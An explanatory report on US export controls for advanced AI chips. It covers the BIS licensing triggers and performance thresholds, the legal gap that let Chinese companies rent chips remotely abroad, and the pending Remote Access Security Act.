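# Gaps in US Enforcement of AI Export Controls: Chips, Cloud Access and Services to Foreign Users

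## How US export rules reach AI chips

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require sellers to get government permission before supplying the most powerful processors to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. Developers use thousands of these chips in data centers to train AI models and run them for users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, imposed the first such rules in October 2022. China has been the main target from the start. BIS said it imposed the rules because advanced chips help countries develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly through the AI models that the chips train.

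Chinese companies have nonetheless kept some access to the restricted computing power. The rules did not cover some of their methods, at least until recently. Some are illegal but hard for inspectors to detect. In other cases, BIS has announced that it will not enforce a rule that formally remains in effect. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what the law covers.

### The statute and the acts it covers

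BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which it issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR, 15 CFR parts 730 to 774). ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments, so most of the chip rules are "interim final rules", which bind sellers while the public is still commenting on them.

The EAR apply to "items", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as commodities, software and technology. The definition does not include services.

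Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can each require a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user or puts it to a new use within one foreign country. For example, when a manufacturer ships a server full of Nvidia chips from California to Singapore, that is an export. If the Singapore distributor sells the server to a firm in Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if the Malaysian firm hands it to another company across town, that is an in-country transfer. US law applies to the server at all three steps, whether or not an American is still involved.

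The EAR also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". This rule has little effect on the technology behind advanced AI chips, because BIS excludes deemed exports from the license requirement (eCFR, *Regional stability*, section 742.6 of the EAR). A "license exception" is a standing authorization in the regulations that lets a seller who meets its conditions go ahead without applying for a license.

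### How BIS measures a chip

BIS's Commerce Control List gives each kind of sensitive item a classification number. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them as 4A090. Nine other entries have a paragraph marked ".z" for products that fall under those entries, for instance because they perform encryption, but contain a chip of the same power.

What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted this measure in its October 2023 rule, after commenters had complained that only a small group of experts could follow the 2022 version. BIS disputed that, but simplified the calculation anyway. It begins with the multiply-accumulate, the operation in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and which makes up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The chip's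 theoretical peak rate for this operation, in trillions per second, is its "MacTOPS". The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied

The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. A chip's TPP is the sum over all its processing units, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which works out to a TPP of 4,800 at either bit length.

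Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022, shows where the calculation can go wrong. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, whose zeros the chip can skip. BIS counts only the rate for dense data, which is half as high, about 990 trillion. The data sheet counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 990 trillion operations per second corresponds to 495 MacTOPS, and the TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, or roughly 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) uses the same round figure, equating 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s.

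A chip falls under paragraph "a" of 3A090, the stricter tier, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without the density test, a designer could stay under 4,800 by making small, dense chips and selling more of them. The H100 has a density of about 19, and its TPP and density are each more than three times the 4,800 and 5.92 thresholds.

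Paragraph "b" covers a lower tier of chips with densities below 5.92. This tier includes chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. 3A090 does not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. In 2023, BIS created a license exception that allows sales to China, after notice to the agency, of graphics cards above that threshold and data-center chips in the lower tier. BIS rewrote many other provisions in November 2026 but did not change these technical parameters, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of that month's rule, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

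### Four things that trigger a license

The most common trigger for a license requirement is the combination of the item and its destination. H100s bound for a data center in Shanghai need a license regardless of the buyer. The chip rules use three of BIS's country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rules treat Macau the same way. Countries in these groups are exempt if they also belong to A:5 or A:6, two lists of closer partners. The October 2022 rule covered only exports to China and Macau. BIS added the other countries a year later because it feared they would pass chips on to China. In November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, again because of the risk of diversion, but excluded buyers whose headquarters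 or ultimate parent is in the United States. H100s for a German carmaker's own computers in Frankfurt do not need a license on the basis of destination.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. The bureau never enforced that requirement and has since rescinded it.

A second trigger is the identity of the recipient. BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign parties that may receive US-controlled items only under a license, which it usually refuses. A listed company can need a license for a chip that an unlisted company may buy freely. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a notice from the trade-law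 firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, factories abroad that make chips to these companies' designs need a BIS license to send the chips to them or to anyone acting for them.

An item can also need an export license because of what the buyer will do with it, under what is called an end-use control. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set up such a control for supercomputers in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A processor too weak for 3A090 still needs a license if the seller knows that it will go into a supercomputer in China. The limits of this control are unclear. In 2023 BIS asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly meet its definition, and how it could exclude them while still covering machines that serve foreign governments. A newer end-use control, in force since November 2026, concerns data centers that supply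 large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and others from D:5 countries or Macau.

The last trigger is the location of the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent. Since November 17, 2023, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a license, wherever the company operates. For example, if a Hangzhou company's Frankfurt subsidiary orders H100s for a data center in that city, the supplier needs a license, even though Germany is an unrestricted destination, the subsidiary is on no list, and its use of the chips may be harmless. BIS justified this headquarters rule by citing the danger that Chinese and other companies of concern would set up cloud or data servers in third countries and continue training AI models there.

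In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the part of the headquarters rule that covers the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. When BIS then stopped enforcing that requirement, sellers had reason to wonder whether the headquarters rule still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, states that it does. BIS has been less clear about what "headquartered" means. In 2023 it asked for comments on the definition and on whether sellers can get the information they would need to apply it.

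### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes it in Taiwan, so a chip can reach its buyer without entering the United States. BIS regulates such chips through the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on American design software and production equipment, so the rule covers far more than American brands.

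BIS initially applied the rule for advanced computing chips to shipments to China and Macau. In October 2023 it extended the rule to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the exceptions already described, and to shipments anywhere in the world for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies if such a company takes part in the deal, for example as purchaser or intermediate consignee.

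A contract manufacturer may not know what a chip can do, because the customer designs it. BIS's rule of thumb is that if a customer from a D:5 country or Macau orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked next to the processor), the manufacturer should assume that the chip probably needs a license until it finds out otherwise. The manufacturer can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of its production process by the area of the die. This tends to overstate the count, so an estimate below 50 billion is enough to show that the presumption doesn't apply. An H100, with about 80 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, meets both criteria.

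Chip designers remained a weak point. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which addresses chip factories and the firms that package and test chips. These companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless its designer has BIS's approval or authorization, or specified checks show that the chip does not. Since November 2026, most designers from the restricted countries can no longer rebut the presumption.

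### What a seller has to know

Several of these requirements depend on what the seller knows. The headquarters rule, as BIS wrote it in 2023, applied when the seller had "knowledge" at the time of shipment that the chips were destined for a company from a D:5 country or Macau. The supercomputer control works the same way. A seller deceived by a well-disguised front company may therefore have needed no license under these provisions, however harmful the shipment.

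The EAR's definition of knowledge limits that excuse because it includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is so, as well as certainty. BIS may infer such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. The standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and came from the US law against foreign bribery. Prosecutors use it there against companies that pay through agents and avoid asking what the agents do with the money.

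In practice, sellers work from a list of warning signs, or "red flags", that BIS publishes. One is a customer who says equipment is not for making advanced chips when it has hardly any other use. Another is a customer who builds things for Chinese companies involved with supercomputers. A seller who meets a red flag must resolve it, usually by getting more information, or else apply for a license or drop the sale. Since the November 2026 rule, BIS also expects a seller of chips for a foreign data center to keep records of how the data center checks its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it is also a red flag if the data center cannot or will not provide those records.

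Under section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as in force in 2024, certain chip-making equipment and materials need a license when the seller knows they are going to a chip plant in China but does not know whether the plant makes advanced chips. No rule this strict applies to ordinary sales of AI chips. For those, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has instead tried to inform companies further down the supply chain. Since 2023, exporters have had to put the 3A090 or 4A090 classification on the commercial invoice, so a foreign reseller who has the invoice can hardly claim not to know what the goods are.

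### How BIS decides on an application

The EAR set a policy for reviewing license applications for each kind of transaction. Under a presumption of denial, BIS denies an application unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs the particular buyer, use and risks without presuming denial. For the five countries it added in November 2026, for example, it considers how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Some applications, mainly for friendlier destinations, have had a presumption of approval.

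The license review policy can matter more than the license requirement itself. The H100 has needed a license for China since the first controls took effect, and until January 2026 applications faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review. The limits are a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H100 is under both. In the eCFR text of June 2026, however, the looser policy covered only end users located in China or Macau. The Hangzhou company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore still faced a presumption of denial for an H100, while its parent in China could get case-by-case review.

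Outsiders can't easily judge how many sellers apply for licenses, because the law restricts what BIS may publish about applications. BIS estimated that the October 2022 controls would add 1,700 applications a year, but it received fewer in the first year. Sellers may have seen little point in applying under a presumption of denial, or they may have had less business that needed a license than BIS expected.

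BIS has changed the rules often enough that the date of a shipment decides which of them applied to it.

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Imposed the first controls on advanced AI chips for China and Macau, with an end-use control for supercomputers |
| October 2023 | Introduced TPP and performance density, more destinations and the headquarters rule, with effect from November 17 |
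| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule and the due-diligence rule for chip factories and packagers |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Moved H200-class chips for users in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | Confirmed in guidance that it still enforced the headquarters rule |
| November 2026 | Brought remote access to chips under license, added five countries and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, with effect from November 19 |

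## Why rented computing power fell outside the rules

A Chinese company that cannot get a license for H100s can rent time on them. The chips stay in someone else's data center and the company uses them over a network, which lawyers call remote access. Until November 2026 most such rentals were lawful, because the EAR govern the movement of items and a renter receives no item. BIS adopted that view in 2009, thirteen years before it imposed the first controls on AI chips.

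### The advisory opinions

The view comes from an advisory opinion, a letter in which BIS explains how the EAR apply to facts a company has described. In October 2008, a company asked BIS about cloud computing and about grid computing, in which customers run programs on a loose group of linked computers. The company said that the software customers downloaded for access was generally open source and that the provider could not see what they ran.

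In a reply dated January 13, 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that providing computing capacity is a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export takes place when someone ships or transmits a commodity, software or technology, and a provider of computing capacity does none of this for the user. A provider does make an export if it sends the customer software subject to the EAR. The EAR also apply to unpublished manuals or technical advice on how to use the system, which customers experienced with rented servers do not need.

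The company also asked BIS who exports the results of a customer's computation. BIS reasoned that the user gets the main benefit from sending the results abroad, so the provider is not the exporter. A user outside the United States cannot be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. By this reasoning, a provider is not the exporter of a model that a customer trains on the provider's chips and then downloads. Providers also did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

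The 2009 letter shows that BIS had controlled access to computing before, through a license exception for computers called APP. The exception barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, in person or over a network. BIS said this condition still bound a cloud provider that had received a computer under the exception. But a cloud spreads each customer's work over many machines, and BIS accepted that the condition could not apply where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

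In 2011 BIS extended this reasoning, concluding that a cloud provider does not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can reach controlled data on its network, since the provider is not the exporter of that data. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended it to programs that customers use online without downloading them. The customer sends its data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. Foreign government users could therefore run certain encryption programs on a server in the United States without a license, even where sending them a copy would have required one.

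Another possible argument was that a customer who operates a controlled machine receives the technology for using it. BIS guidance had ruled this out in 2004, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, a lawyer's commentary. Under that guidance, a foreign national receives "use" technology only when given information for all six activities in the EAR's definition, from operation and installation to overhaul and refurbishing. Logging in to a server provides far less information than that.

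Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that the three cloud opinions are narrow. Each answers one company's facts and covers the duties of providers, not users, and BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud. The 2009 letter says that different facts may lead to different obligations. Still, there was little other official guidance. When Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, reviewed the field, BIS was the only main US export agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that guidance, and according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), they had worked that way for nearly twenty years by 2026.

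Suppose the Hangzhou company rents H100s in 2024 from a Malaysian firm with a data center in Johor. The shipment to Johor did not need a license based on its destination, because Malaysia was not yet on the restricted list. The buyer was Malaysian and not on any list, and the chips were not going into a supercomputer in China. When the Hangzhou company logs in, its training data travel to Johor, the chips process them, and a trained model travels back. The chips stay in Johor and their owner does not change. To stop the rental, BIS would have had to find another part of the rules that applied.

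### Chips supplied "for" a Chinese company

The headquarters rule came closest to covering rented computing power. It clearly applies if the Hangzhou company buys the H100s and houses them in Johor, but it was less clear whether it covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the October 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, but did not expressly include chips when only their computing power goes to that entity. Many in the industry took this to mean that renting was allowed, and demand for the chips rose in China's neighbors as it fell in China.

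BIS disagreed, but it explained its reading only in November 2026, in the rule on remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS believes the 2023 requirement already applied when a company from a D:5 country or Macau was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, where "primary" means using more than 50 percent of the total compute. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that BIS has in effect made the ban retroactive, since the rentals had seemed lawful, at least as BIS enforced the rules.

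Even on BIS's reading, the test can exclude large customers because it measures a customer's share of a data center, not how much computing power the customer gets. A Chinese company that rents 300 of the 500 chips in a small data center is the primary user. One that rents 4,000 of 10,000 chips is not, although it has more than thirteen times as many. The wording also seems to apply to one customer at a time. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 30 percent of a data center, Chinese customers use 90 percent of it, but none of them rents more than half. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia would stop selling to buyers that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese firms. This limit, which Nvidia set itself, seems to add the tenants together.

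The rules were also limited by what the seller knew at the time of shipment. A distributor that delivered to a data center in Johor before it had signed any Chinese tenants had no such tenants to know about.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also have attached conditions to export licenses, for instance by forbidding a foreign data center to rent its chips to Chinese companies. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that BIS had this power and chose not to use it, probably because it did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. For example, the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips made customer checks against unauthorized remote access a condition of the license. But BIS can attach conditions only where a license is required. Chips for a Malaysian buyer did not need one in 2024, so BIS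 would first have had to extend the license requirement to Malaysia, as it did two years later.

### US persons and the May 2025 policy statement

Some restrictions apply to the person providing a service rather than to an item. Section 744.6 of the EAR covers "US persons", which broadly means US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. In the 2009 opinion, BIS confirmed that this section covers cloud services, even though the EAR otherwise do not. At the time, the section required a license for any service that a US person knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

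This restriction rarely affected a rental like the one in Johor. The Malaysian owner is not a US person. An American provider is, but the restriction applies only if it knows that the customer is doing weapons work, and providers say they generally do not look at what their customers run. Treasury Department sanctions are a separate limit and can forbid services to particular countries and people outright. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (July 2026) concluded that US export controls did not generally stop data centers from selling remote access to customers who could not have received the chips.

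BIS tried to get more out of these provisions on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the agency presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, describes three activities that may need a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, or anyone else, when the supplier knows that the recipient will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau;
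- turning chips that a provider already has to that purpose, which counts as an in-country transfer;
- any support or service by a US person that may help with such training.

The second item matters most for the law on renting. It let BIS apply its rules to chips that had already arrived, because it treated a new use of the hardware as a transfer. BIS built on this idea in November 2026.

The statement is a weak control on renting, though. A license is required only when there is knowledge that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. A provider that trains an ordinary shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, and has no reason to suspect anything else, does not meet that condition. A cautious compliance officer might read the statement more broadly, because its description of each activity mentions only knowledge that the training is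 for a company from a D:5 country. The statement covers training but does not mention running a finished model for users, which also takes large amounts of computing power.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* also notes that the statement is guidance, not a regulation, although BIS now expects companies to find out more about their customers. BIS warned that it may put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that could support these military uses for companies from D:5 countries, even if those parties have broken no rule. Being listed could be worse than a fine for a data center in Johor that needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips.

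### A proposal to identify cloud customers

Each of these provisions depends on somebody knowing who the customer is, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to find out. *Export Controls Evolving for Infosec Threats to Cloud, SaaS, IaaS, AI Platforms*, published on JD Supra, explains that the proposal relied on Executive Order 13984, which concerns malicious cyber activity, and so did not depend on the definition of an export. US companies that rent out servers and storage would have had to run a know-your-customer (KYC) program and verify the identity of users who open or keep accounts, under minimum standards set by Commerce. According to Security Magazine, they would also have had to pass the same duties on to their foreign resellers, whose customers they often cannot see. Commerce was also considering controls on the use of restricted chips to provide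 cloud training for large AI models.

The proposal does not seem to have become a binding rule. Reviews of the restrictions on cloud companies by Latham & Watkins in March 2026 and Freshfields in July do not mention a duty to check customers' identities. The proposal would have closed only part of the gap. A Chinese company that truthfully identified itself could still have rented the chips, and the owner of the Johor data center would have had no duty to check if it was not reselling an American company's service. But a provider that had verified a customer's ownership could hardly have claimed later that it did not know who the customer was.

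The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department but would not require them to (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

### Chips inside the United States

US export controls have a weaker hold on chips in the United States than on chips abroad, because they apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, all of which involve a foreign country. When Nvidia sells a server to an American cloud company for a data center in Virginia, the sale is none of these. Tan notes that this is true even if the buyer is the US subsidiary of a foreign parent.

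Most of the methods that might have worked for chips in Johor therefore fail for chips in Virginia. BIS cannot set license conditions, because the sale needs no license. It cannot treat a new use of the chips as an in-country transfer, because the chips are not in a foreign country. The deemed export rule does not help either, because a customer who runs programs on a chip receives no technology or source code. That leaves the limits on US persons, which bind an American cloud company but still depend on its knowing that the customer is doing something like weapons work.

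Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent some computing power in the United States but prefer other countries, because Washington has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence at home. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, allows the government to collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud companies. Tan warns that if the government closed off only the foreign data centers, Chinese companies would have a reason to turn to American ones.

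### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have been trying since 2024 to extend the export control statute to cover remote access. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act that September, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

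The bill makes remote access a fourth regulated act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines it as a foreign person gaining access to an item subject to US jurisdiction through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill also adds remote access to ten sections of ECRA, including those on licenses and penalties.

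The bill uses the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which BIS generally treats as equivalent to "subject to the EAR", according to Latham & Watkins. That covers every item located in the United States, as well as American items and many foreign-made ones abroad. An H100 in Virginia is therefore already subject to the EAR, but a foreign customer who logs in to use it does not export it. Under the bill, BIS could require a license for the customer's access itself.

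The bill's negligence standard is lower than the knowledge standard in most chip controls, so a company would find it harder to excuse itself by not having asked. The bill states, however, that it does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case. The bill itself imposes no controls. BIS would have to write regulations saying which items, customers and uses need a license, and Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of its plans but would not need their approval. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) suggests that some cloud services might remain unaffected because the Secretary must make a determination.

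The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower in almost every respect. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
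| Means of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services |
| Examples of risk | None in the definition | Surveillance that undermines human rights, training of dangerous AI models, offensive cyber tools |

The most specific criticism of the bill concerns the means of access it covers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents bare servers, processors and storage. Cloud companies also sell managed platforms, where the provider runs the servers and the customer supplies a model and data. A Chinese developer who could no longer rent bare servers might train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the bill while keeping the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List. The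 House text goes further and appears to include finished software that people use online, which could give BIS power over access to American AI models.

### Whether BIS needed a new law

The bill's supporters say that BIS could not act without it. McCormick stated in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), which announced the Senate version, that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries train AI models on American chips remotely. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, makes the same claim in its endorsement. Export Law Blog agrees that BIS lacks this authority but argues that remote access was settled policy rather than a loophole, because ECRA covers the same acts and items as the statutes before it and BIS had openly applied those limits to the cloud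 since 2009. The blog also doubts that BIS could ever find out who is using a server on the other side of the world.

According to Tan, BIS always had the power to restrict renting from foreign data centers through the conditions it set on chip exports. BIS took a similar position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which attached its new data-center control to exports, reexports and transfers of chips, although Congress had not passed the bill. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA supports every part of that rule, which opens it to a legal challenge.

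Much of the disagreement comes from treating the power to control chip exports and the power to control chip rentals as one. BIS has long controlled hardware according to its end use, and a chip in Johor is hardware that someone exported. Requiring a license for chips that will serve Chinese customers is a new application of that method, and the case that BIS needed a new statute for it is fairly weak. Requiring a license for the rental itself is different, because under the 2009 opinion the rental is not subject to the EAR at all, and for chips in the United States there is no export to regulate. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act therefore seem to be right that regulating rentals requires a new statute. BIS's own conduct also counts against a broad reading of its powers. According to WilmerHale, the agency had backed the Act, apparently on the premise that it needed Congress to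 act.

### The bill and the defense act

The Senate version has been before the Banking Committee since its introduction. In January 2026, Baker McKenzie doubted that the Senate would give the bill regular floor time but thought it might pass by unanimous consent. The other route was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Lawler offered his whole bill as an amendment to it in June 2026. The House apparently left the amendment out, since the defense bill it passed contained no provisions comparable to the chip restrictions under discussion in the Senate, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

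Negotiators reopened the question after the November elections. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing people familiar with the talks, that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put three chip bills into the final defense package on December 3, 2026: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The Remote Access Security Act is not among them.

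Part of the purpose of Lawler's bill may survive in the AI OVERWATCH Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised text of that act that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Lawler's bill is wider, since it would let BIS decide which items and which foreign users to cover. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

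## How Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and how many

While Congress was debating remote access, Chinese companies were already using it to train some of their best-known models. In November 2025, Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, attributes this to two people with direct knowledge. Training abroad had increased steadily since that April, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A data-center operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the business was "all legally compliant". Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to requests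 for comment.

### How the leases work

Chinese companies typically lease capacity in a data center that a non-Chinese company owns and runs. The owner buys, installs and maintains Nvidia chips, and the Chinese company uses them remotely. Until November 2026, exporting these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Japan generally required no US license. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

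Long contracts matter because operators in the region borrow heavily. They have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, according to an analysis by the French bank Natixis that The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* summarized in November 2026. Natixis cites a cost model for a cluster of B200s, one of Nvidia's newer data-center chips, financed mostly with debt. In the model, the owner must rent out the cluster about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. A Chinese technology company that commits to a whole cluster for years removes most of the risk of falling short of that level.

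The company that owns a data center often does not own the chips inside it. Natixis found that 84 percent of Southeast Asian data centers use co-location, in which a business rents space in a shared building and installs its own servers. Under the headquarters rule, a Chinese company needed a license to install its own H100s in such a space, but it could rent H100s from a non-Chinese company that had installed them there. The Wall Street Journal reported, for instance, that ByteDance has obtained Nvidia computing power through a company called Aolani Cloud. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, notes that DAMAC, a company from the United Arab Emirates, has reportedly supplied Alibaba.

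ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to own chips abroad. They applied for licenses to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without action, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and US policy. ChinaTalk calculates that those chips would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies were already renting abroad.

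Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in an Indonesian data center to train models for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tencent reportedly also had a five-year lease on 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle. Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, though no published rule clearly forbade it at that point. US officials could evidently influence an American provider informally, which is harder with an operator that has little business in the United States.

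Lawyers and officials disagree mainly about leases in which a single Chinese company takes most of a data center, because BIS now says that its 2023 headquarters rule already covered a tenant using more than half of the computing power. Outsiders can rarely identify these leases. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-center sites in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. But outsiders can't determine from this figure what share of the chips at either site the customer uses, or who owns the chips.

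*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, trained partly on restricted US chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Renting chips in Thailand was not in itself illegal, so the legal question would be who bought the chips, and for whom. Similar questions surround Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

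### What limits the practice

Chinese companies cannot move all their work abroad, because China does not allow its technology companies to send private data out of the country. If a Chinese bank wants Alibaba to adapt a Qwen model using the bank's customer records, Alibaba has to do that training in China. But it can first train the underlying model in Johor on text that is not private, then bring the model back to China to adapt it. The data rules therefore limit renting chips abroad mainly for customizing models, and much less for the large initial training runs that need the best chips.

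Distance is probably a smaller obstacle. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggested that Chinese companies likely could not use rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances. A reader objected in the comments that this latency should not hinder training. That seems right, because during training the chips exchange data constantly with each other inside one building, while the customer only has to send data and instructions and collect results. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly already training abroad, and ChinaTalk's own November article treats rented clusters as suitable for training the most advanced models.

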